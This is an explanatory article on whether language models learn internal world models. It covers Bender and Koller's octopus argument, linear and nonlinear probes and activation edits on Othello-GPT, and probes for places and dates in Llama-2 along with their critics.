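# Do language models learn world models? Othello-GPT, linear probes, and representations of space and time

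## What the dispute was about, and how a model's insides can be tested

A language model is a neural network trained only to estimate how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Since about 2020, researchers have argued over what such a network learns from this training. Some think it learns a vast store of patterns about which words follow which. Others think it forms an internal model of whatever produced the text, such as the board behind a list of moves or the map behind many mentions of cities. Writers often call this a "world model", though they disagree about how much the term requires. In the weaker sense, a network has a world model if its internal numbers encode the current state of the thing the text is about. Stronger senses also require the network to encode the rules by which that state changes, or to be able to use its model to answer questions that never came up in training.

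Several groups ran experiments in 2021 on whether language models learn world models. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then looked for a representation of the board inside it. In 2023, researchers looked for representations of places and dates in Meta's Llama-2. People have cited the Othello and Llama-2 results against a sceptical position that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors set out in two papers.

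### The sceptical case

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker wants to get across by using e. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, which stay constant across uses. Because text contains only the expressions, not the intents or conventional meanings paired with them, they conclude that no amount of text is enough for a learner to work out either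 relation.

The argument also assumes that the expressions do not carry enough trace of the intents for a clever learner to reconstruct them. Bender and Koller support this premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus, which has never seen rope or a coconut, replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept that, because A supplies the meaning. But when a bear attacks and A, who has some sticks, begs for advice on making a weapon, the octopus cannot give any. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, returned "You're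 not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a message like A's.

This example combines two different failures. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and that does seem to follow from its situation. The claim that it could not write useful advice is a prediction about text, and such predictions have tended to be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that Bender and Koller also claimed in their 2020 paper that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Language models have long been able to do this. However, Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, and most chat systems now get other kinds of training as well.

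Bender and Koller give the example of a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They say it could not do so, because it would never have seen a program's inputs and outputs. Colleagues objected that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state what output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller agreed but answered that a learner could benefit from such tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. Whether a learner needs to be equipped this way, or can learn to interpret tests by predicting text, seems to be an empirical question. Ordinary prose is full of similar material, such as distances, dates, and reports of what happened when somebody tried something.

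The better-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), came a year later and was mainly about biased training data and the harms of deploying very large models. In passing, they argued that a model produces text without communicative intent or a "model of the world", and that the text seems coherent because readers supply the coherence. They cited experiments in which models lost their high scores on tests of understanding once the testers removed accidental cues. In one that Bender and Koller describe, the language model BERT fell to chance on a test of argument comprehension after researchers added negated versions of the examples. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender has kept to this view. Bender (2024) prefers the term "corpus model" because, she says,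 such a system models the distribution of word forms in text, and The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which she attributed correct output to chance.

### Two claims under one phrase

The 2021 definition of a "stochastic parrot" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" and doing so "without any reference to meaning". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds at least seven claims under this label, though people tend to quote the definition as a single charge. A commenter adds another claim, about the link between words and things. Two of these claims matter for experiments on a model's insides.

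One view is that models learn only surface statistics, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the sequence. This is a claim about what the network contains, so anyone with access to the network can check it. If a network trained on game moves encodes the board and relies on that encoding to make its predictions, the claim is false for that network.

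The other is that text alone cannot connect words to the world. Internal structure does not settle this. Suppose the octopus had used years of overheard talk to work out an accurate plan of both islands, with the huts, beaches and palm groves at the right relative distances. It would have gone well beyond surface statistics, but it still could not point to a palm tree. Bender and Koller allow for something like this when they grant that neural networks capture aspects of meaning such as similarity between words, which they call a weak reflection of actual meaning.

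Structure bears indirectly on the second claim. An octopus with a good map would need to glimpse only two or three landmarks to place the rest. It also had to build that map from the messages, which counts against the premise that form carries too little information about the world. Someone who defines meaning as communicative intent can accept all of this without changing their view.

### The rival hypothesis, and a first test from outside

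People who expect prediction to produce a world model usually argue from compression. A network has a fixed number of weights, and it must predict far more sequences than those weights could store. In chess, for example, a table of which move followed which history is useless after a couple of dozen moves, because by then almost every game is new. A mechanism that tracks where the pieces are works for every game. Training strengthens whatever lowers prediction error, so it may produce a representation of the underlying process because nothing else predicts as well with the same number of weights. This isn't guaranteed, since a large enough collection of partial rules might predict almost as well.

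Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tried it. They trained a network of GPT-2's design from scratch on 200,000 games, written as the squares each piece left and reached. Then they gave it the opening 51 to 100 moves of unseen games, plus the square of the piece about to move, and checked where it sent the piece. The destination was legal 97.7% of the time. With 15,000 training games the figure was 74.0%. In a variant they mixed piece names into some of the training moves, so that they could prompt with "N" for knight and see which square came back; the network located pieces correctly in 99.6 to 100% of cases, though the names had given it extra help in learning the board. (Chess remains in use for this purpose: *Chess-World-Model* (2026) turns it into a benchmark of ten million games for comparing network designs.)

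These scores are impressive, but they all measure the network's output. When the prompt named a piece that could legally move but that the player had not moved, the first network's accuracy fell to 91.9%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the drop to training on real games, where sensible moves matter more than legal ones. A sceptic could attribute it to the network relying on a patchwork of habits. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at what happens inside the network between input and output.

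### Reading a network's activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens: words or pieces of words in ordinary text, single squares such as e2 in the chess network. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, of which the chess network has 77. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token likelier. The quantity it minimises is

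−Σ log p(next token | all earlier tokens),

summed over the training text. No term in it refers to boards, pieces or places.

The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, or vector, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and it starts as a representation of the token. Each layer computes a result from the vector and from information at other positions, then adds that result to the vector. A last step converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The chess network has 12 layers, and each of its vectors holds 768 numbers. If the network keeps track of a bishop, those numbers must encode the bishop's square.

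To find it, researchers use a probe. They run the network on many inputs whose true state they know, save the vector x at some layer, and train a small separate model to predict the state from x. A linear probe computes

softmax(Wx).

A linear probe that classifies a square as empty, black or white has three rows of weights in W, each as long as x. Multiplying a row by x, number by number, and adding up the products gives the score for one answer. The softmax turns the three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, and the further x extends in that direction, the higher the score. So when a linear probe succeeds, the network stores the fact in about the simplest form possible. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of its own and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces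 negative numbers with zero. It can detect things that no weighted sum can, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a linear probe to answer Bender and Koller directly. (This is Belinda Li; Kenneth Li led the Othello work.) They further trained two text models, BART and T5, on short stories about pouring and draining beakers or exploring rooms in a text game, then probed for the state of the beakers or game world at the end of a story. On T5, the probe got every fact right in 14.3% of the beaker stories and 53.8% of the game stories. Guessing that nothing had changed since the start scored 0% and 9.7%.

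### Why a good probe score is not enough

A probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The activations always hold traces of the input, so a powerful probe with plenty of examples could in principle learn the rules of chess and reconstruct the board from the moves. Li, Nye and Andreas guarded against this by using a probe too weak to work out the state from the words. They also ran it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Measured per beaker rather than per story, the probe's accuracy on T5 was 75.5%, only 10.6 points more than its 64.9% on the random network. Guessing that nothing had changed was right 62.7% of the time.

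In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether text-only models arrange colour words the way human vision arranges colours. They fitted a linear map from the models' vectors for colour words to CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance matches how different two colours look. As a control, they shuffled the colours and fitted the map again. The score is the share of variance explained with the real colours minus the share explained with the shuffled ones. The best model scored 0.78, while simple counts of which words appear next to colour words on the web scored 0.72. Abdou and colleagues judge the language models markedly better, and larger models beat smaller ones on their other measure of alignment, but word counts come close on this one. It seems that surface statistics can themselves capture some of the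 world's structure, so learning them and learning a world model are not cleanly opposed. A probe score is therefore hard to interpret without its floor, the score that a predictor reaches from simple features of the input alone.

A second mistake is to assume that a model uses the information in its activations to make its predictions, when it may not. Kenneth Li (2023), in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates this with a crow that listens at a window while two friends play Othello and call out their moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves too, and one of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The layout alone doesn't show that the crow uses the seeds, since they might be a by-product of its listening. But when someone rearranges them and the crow calls out a move that is legal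 only in the new arrangement, it is fair to conclude that the crow was using them. Li adds that none of this settles whether the crow "understands" anything.

Rearranging the seeds is an intervention. The experimenter leaves the input alone, changes some activations partway through the run, and checks whether the output changes as it should if those activations encode the state. Li, Nye and Andreas did this with a synthetic version of their beaker stories. Two stories began with the same beakers, but one ended with the first beaker drained and the other with the second drained. In the activations from the first story, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding ones from the other story. No text had produced this mixture, which should represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared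 with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered stories.

This experiment is stronger evidence than any probe score because it shows that changing the activations changes the output. But it is coarse. Swapping whole vectors transfers everything they contain, so the experiment does not show how the network encodes emptiness. Li, Nye and Andreas also say they cannot tell whether the model's mistakes come from mistakes in its internal state.

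Researchers have to answer three questions with evidence of this kind: whether the state can be read out of the activations well above baseline, whether the network uses it when predicting, and whether it carries over to tasks other than the one that produced it. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next. Li, Nye and Andreas had a qualified yes to the first two, in a task involving a handful of beakers. The third question is closest to the octopus's problem, which began when A stopped making small talk and asked for something new.

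## Othello-GPT: a hidden board found in 2022 and read linearly in 2023

Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, and working out the board from that list is hard because each move also changes the colour of discs already on the board. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs, with black going first. The 8-by-8 board starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every disc trapped this way. A player with no legal move passes.

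Flipping makes the board hard to compute. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, and the same disc can flip many times in a game. Whether it flips at move 30 depends on the colours around it at that point, which depend on earlier flips, and so on back to the opening. A programmer would keep a copy of the board and update it after every move. A transformer has no such loop. It has a fixed number of layers, eight in this case, for a game of up to 60 moves. Only empty squares are easy to identify, because no disc ever leaves the board, so a square outside the centre is empty exactly when the move list doesn't mention it.

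### What the network learned from moves alone

Li and colleagues built no knowledge of the board's layout into the network. It has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and each token is just an index, so nothing marks C4 as a neighbour of B4. Each residual-stream vector holds 512 numbers. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. Later researchers mostly studied the synthetic version, whose training favours legal moves but not good ones in particular.

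On games it had not seen, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The championship version's figure was 5.17%, and an untrained network's was 93.29%. To rule out memorised games, Li and colleagues used the fact that Othello has only four possible opening moves. They removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained again on 20 million of the remaining games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. (Different move orders can lead to the same board, so the network may have met some of the test positions by another route, but it had never met the sequences.)

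They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20% at every layer. The same kind of probe was wrong 27 to 29% of the time on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. An average position has about 34 discs on its 64 squares, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 27% of the time. Even the trained network's 20% error rate isn't evidence that it computes the board, since Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, got about 80% of squares right from summaries of the move list that ignore flips.

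Nonlinear probes were far more accurate. Their error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. On the random network it stayed at about 26%, so the probes can't have been working out much of the board themselves, and Othello-GPT must do most of the tracking of flips. The championship version, trained on far less data, had a best error rate of 9.4%.

### Changing one square inside the network

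To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc, and the aim is to make the network predict as if the disc were black. They run the game through the first few layers and take the vector x at the latest move. They write down the board B′ that they want the probe to report, which differs from the current one only at E6, and compute the probe's loss L, a number that is large when the probe gives B′ a low probability. In ordinary training they would reduce L by adjusting the probe's weights. Here they keep the weights fixed and adjust the activations:

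x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the probe reports a black disc on E6.

The next layer also draws on the vectors at earlier moves, which still encode the original board, and this partly undoes a single edit. So the researchers put x′ back, run one layer, edit again, and repeat this through the last layer. Starting at the fourth layer, which means editing five layers, worked best.

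The score compares the network's predictions with the legal moves on B′. If B′ allows N legal moves, the score takes the N squares to which the network gives the highest probability, then counts the illegal squares included and the legal squares missed. On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors and the edited one 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the edits cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Because no legal sequence of moves leads to this second set of boards, the network cannot have got the right answers by remembering which replies follow which sequences.

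The same method can show which discs matter to a prediction. Li and colleagues change each square in turn, record how far the probability of the chosen move drops, and colour the board accordingly to produce what they call a latent saliency map. The squares that matter are almost always the ones that make the move legal in the version trained on synthetic games, but many others also matter in the championship version, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

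### The switch from black and white to mine and theirs

The network used the board but apparently stored it in a form that no weighted sum could read. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the reverse-engineering of neural networks), suspected that the probing method was more powerful than it should need to be. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) reports what Nanda found in about 20 hours of analyzing the network.

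The clue came from single neurons that fired on every other move. When black was to move, neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to fire if D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one. When white was to move, it seemed to fire if the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one belonging to the player whose turn it was. The neuron also seemed to fire only if C0 was empty (Nanda numbers the rows from zero). C0, D1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move.

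Nanda concluded that the network labels each disc "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. This makes sense because the network has to predict both players' moves. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so one set of rules based on "mine" and "theirs" works for both players.

It also explains why the linear probes failed. For one occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then m = c × t is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose the network stores m and t, each along its own direction. There are four cases:

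| Player to move | Disc | t | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for colour needs numbers a, b and d such that am + bt + d is positive when the disc is black and negative when it is white. The two black rows require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, which together give d > 0. The two white rows require −a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, which together give d < 0. Since d cannot be both positive and negative, no weighted sum of m and t recovers the colour.

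A probe with a hidden layer needs only two hidden units. The colour is c = |m + t| − 1, as the table confirms, because m + t is 2 or −2 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. The absolute value is easy to build from the ReLU function:

c = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1.

Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probes had learned something like this, but did not check it in the post. Linear probes trained separately on black's turns and on white's turns gave some evidence of the underlying pattern. Both read colour almost perfectly, and their directions were nearly the negatives of each other. A single linear probe trained on all the moves has to fit both directions at once, and they cancel out.

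Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tested the idea systematically on the synthetic network. Linear probes that classified each square as mine, theirs or empty were right on 90.9% of squares at the first layer and up to 99.6% at later ones. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were right on about 75%. Guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game was right on 61.8%.

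Editing also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent. On the flipping test, this left 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. The 2022 method searched through activation space, so it might have pushed the network into a state unlike any it normally enters and produced the right output by accident. Such an accident is far less likely when the edit uses a single direction per square.

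### Why it mattered whether the board was linear

Many interpretability researchers assume that networks represent facts as directions in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis, and much of their method depends on it. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so its projection onto any direction splits exactly into a contribution from each component. If a direction represents "E6 is mine", a researcher can find out which components contributed to it.

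Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how the network works out which squares are empty. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one position to another, spread the record of each played move to later positions. The output of the first layer's heads for a square points nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite. A probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before those heads act and 98.9% afterwards. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the mine/theirs encoding. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the squares that the latest move had flipped. They did not find out how the network computes all the colours. Late in a game, the correct legal moves often appear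 at an earlier layer than the complete board.

A truly nonlinear board would have made this tracing much harder, and the 2022 results seemed to point that way. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, thought the network's representation really was nonlinear. Olah turned out to be right, and Wattenberg co-wrote the paper that confirmed it. Because the prediction came before the result, it is more persuasive than an explanation fitted afterwards, although Nanda calls it only "moderate evidence", and it concerns one small network.

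Nanda and colleagues raise a problem with counting this result as evidence for linearity. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. If researchers may redefine a feature until it comes out linear, the linearity hypothesis could fit any result. This worry is weaker for Othello-GPT because the network's neurons gave Nanda and colleagues the idea for the new feature before anyone trained a probe for it, and because adding the feature's vector changes the network's predictions of legal moves as expected.

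They also use this result to warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. Black and white seemed the obvious labels because people see an Othello board that way. When a probe fails, the researcher may only have tested for the wrong feature.

The linear probes for mine, theirs and empty use 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a rule for combining them. It reaches the same 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters, and edits based on it leave almost no errors. They also recovered the ordinary linear probes from its parameters, and suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure, in which squares and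 colours are distinct parts. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a network trained on Sudoku also has a linear world model. This world model is organised around the groups of cells that the rules constrain, whereas a person would probably have looked for one fact per cell.

### Replications

Several groups have since found the linear representation of the board again, but many of them probed the same network, which Li and colleagues had released. For example, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained new linear probes on it in *From States to Dynamics* and reached 99.4%. This confirms the original measurement, but showing that other networks learn the same thing requires training new ones.

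Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, probed and edited the board representations in networks of one to eight layers. In their eight-layer network, linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy when squares were labelled mine or theirs and about 76% when they were labelled black or white, close to the earlier results. Their smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones, but editing that board did not change the predicted moves to match. Edits did work in a network with four layers and one head, much as they did in the eight-layer network. Even in the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, though probe accuracy there was close to its peak.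 Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board by that point.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report a broader replication with a different kind of evidence. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. With the full synthetic data set, each model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and consider their evidence considerably stronger than the earlier probing results.

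Yuan and Søgaard's alignment test compares models with each other, not with the board. They take the final-layer vectors of two models, learn a linear map from one set to the other without using information about which vectors correspond, and report the average cosine similarity after mapping. Scores are often high, such as 91.3% for GPT-2 and BART on synthetic games. However, two models could resemble each other because they had picked up the same surface statistics. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage their predictions on synthetic games were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so high similarity is evidently compatible with a poor grasp of the rules. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a square's closest neighbour in the model's vectors was often its neighbour on the board. This hints more directly that the model encodes the board, but they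 show it only for selected positions. The study is good evidence that many kinds of language model can learn legal play, but much weaker evidence that they all encode the board.

The most informative replication so far, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), trained new eight-layer networks on standard Othello and on variants, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Linear probes that classify each square as mine, theirs or empty worked on every variant. When a network learned two games at once, vectors from a probe trained on one game could edit the network's internal board in the other almost as well as vectors from that game's own probe.

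Another variant kept the rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. In a network trained on both versions, the directions used for the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the same procedure was applied to randomly shuffled directions. The two versions have the same geometry despite their different tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network stores only correlations between particular tokens.

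Representing the board was unusually useful to all these networks, because their entire task is legal play and the board is all the information that task requires. Nanda estimates that Othello-GPT uses about 128 of its 512 dimensions for the board, two per square. A model of ordinary text has far more to represent and can often rely on simpler shortcuts. Nanda guesses that such a model will represent a part of the world only where doing so reduces its prediction error enough to justify the space.

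## Places and dates in Llama-2, and whether they form a map

Ordinary text doesn't describe a single board, so researchers trying to repeat the Othello result in a real language model have to choose which part of the world to look for. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) chose geography and history. They studied Llama-2, a family of text models with 7, 13 or 70 billion weights, and tested whether its activations for a name such as "Caspian Sea" or "Cleopatra" contain the place's coordinates or the person's dates.

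They ran each name through the model and saved the residual-stream vector at the name's last token, the first point at which the model has read the whole name. Then they fitted a linear probe at every layer by ridge regression. If A has one row of activations per name and Y holds the true coordinates or dates, the probe's weights W minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in its training examples. This matters because each vector in the largest model holds 8,192 numbers.

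Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes on names left out of the fitting, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. These are the scores for the 70-billion-weight model:

| Names | Number | Target | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
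|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Nonlinear probes do barely better than linear ones, and sometimes worse. Probe scores rise through the first half of the layers and then level off, and larger models generally score higher. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name barely changes the scores, so the model seems to retrieve a location whenever it reads a place name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowers the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected.

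### Whether the model or the probe supplies the geography

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the possibility that probes could draw a recognisable map of the world even if Llama-2 stored only which country each place is in. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Peru" and so on. A latitude probe could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. A longitude probe could do the same with longitude, and together they would put every place at the centre of its country. The probes would have learned where the countries are from the coordinates in their training data.

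Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that predicting each place's location as the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than the R² of any Llama-2 probe, so the headline figure of 0.911 does not rule out that the model encodes only which country each place is in.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one whole country left out, then used them to predict the locations of that country's cities and landmarks. They measured proximity error, the share of all the probe's predictions that fall closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For world places in the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction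 relative to the others, but not at the right absolute position. If the model represented only which country each place is in, a probe trained without Peru could not do this, because it would have learned no weight for "in Peru". Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence, because broader features such as "in South America" could also produce it.

Barenholtz ran a much harsher test, leaving whole continents out of the probe's training data. For Llama-2-7b, R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. This partly tests extrapolation, since a probe trained without the Americas is unlikely to predict longitudes that far west.

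Positions within a country are more informative. After subtracting each country's average, Barenholtz found correlations of only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude between the Llama-2-7b probe's predictions and the true values. But when he removed everything in the activations that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had mostly learned to sort places by country, because that reduced its error most, and had missed finer information in the activations. Llama-2 seems to encode more than which country a place is in, but much less than an accurate map.

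Leaving a century out of the training data hurt the probes for dates less than leaving out a country hurt the probes for places. For historical figures, Llama-2-70b's proximity error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. But a probe trained on the 14th and 16th centuries can interpolate to the 15th. When Barenholtz withheld much longer periods, R² for Llama-2-7b dropped from 0.78 to 0.19.

### Neurons that track places and dates

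Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found several whose activation tracks the location or date of whatever the input names. Training on next-token prediction alone produced these neurons, so a probe can't have created them by learning geography from the labels it was trained on.

Neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. They then fixed the neuron at a range of values and found that this could change the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. This is the same kind of intervention that Li and colleagues ran on Othello-GPT, but Gurnee and Tegmark tried it on only three examples.

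For places they ran a weaker test. They set a space neuron to zero and looked for the words the model then predicted much worse. With one neuron, many of these words were "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes there. With another, most were codes from a system for classifying climates. The neurons evidently help the model predict geographic text, but a neuron that helps predict "Europe" could just as well encode membership of a continent as a position on a map.

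### "Literal world models" and the reply

The abstract of the first version, from October 2023, said that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". Gurnee announced "a literal map of the world" in a thread on X, which the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces. Tegmark wrote there that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots". The 2024 ICLR version more modestly says that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model". It also acknowledges that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic causal model, which could predict how things change. The experiments fit this later wording much better. Even in the first version, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" the link to a fuller causal model.

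Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, accepted the paper's data but not its conclusion. He argued that a correlation between activations and locations isn't a model unless the system can use it to draw inferences. He also relayed a test proposed by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The map in the paper puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic, so Davis suggested asking the language model how far one of them is from a city the map places correctly. If the model relies on this map, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis would bet at very long odds that the answer won't show this error.

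This is a good test in principle because it predicts a specific mistake. But the map Davis has in mind is the probe's output. If the activations don't clearly indicate whether a place is American or European, the prediction that minimises squared error lies somewhere between the two, in the Atlantic. So a city in the ocean may show only that the information was incomplete, or that the probe decoded it poorly.

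Davis also objected that longitude in the paper runs from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends meeting. This is a limitation of the probe, which has to predict a single number, and it would arise however the model stored longitude. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) instead trained probes to minimise distance over the Earth's surface, so that 180° east and 180° west count as the same line. On GPT-Neo, a smaller language model, these probes produced a map that separated countries more cleanly.

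Marcus's complaint about whether the model uses these representations is harder to answer. The time-neuron experiment partly answers it for dates, but Gurnee and Tegmark have no equivalent experiment for coordinates.

### Editing a city's location

Chen and colleagues tried to fill that gap. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, two models with under 2 billion weights each, and then used the probes' gradients to change a city's activations, much as Li and colleagues had done for Othello discs. In one experiment they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier that read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan and China. The shift was in the right direction but too small to change the classifier's answer from Japan.

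Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo's own predictions, using prompts that ended "is located in the country of". Moving the activations towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, while moving them away cut it by about 0.5, to nearly zero. They take the second result as proof that the model uses the information, and explain the first by saying that the model was already close to its best. But they moved the activations away by taking 80 steps to maximize a probe's error, which can push activations far outside their normal range, where a model might fail at any task. They describe a control with random noise for the classifier but not for this experiment. In Othello-GPT, editing one disc changed the model's predictions to the moves that were legal on the edited board. The edit that moved Tokyo to Argentina had no effect this specific.

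Edits have worked better for the layout of objects in a described scene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering along three spatial directions changed a model's answers as intended in 74.3% of 600 trials. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left" but 5% for "behind". This task is closer to tracking an Othello board than to locating real places, since the model has to work out the arrangement from the prompt instead of recalling it.

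### How much of the map is already in the words

Marcus was right that the basic finding was old. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities with latent semantic analysis, which compresses counts of the words that occur together in documents. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this work but say these studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and got fairly weak correlations. In his newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, the researcher Sebastian Ruder called the result largely unsurprising and wanted direct comparisons with older models. Gurnee and Tegmark had not tested older models on their own lists of names, so their scores had no baseline.

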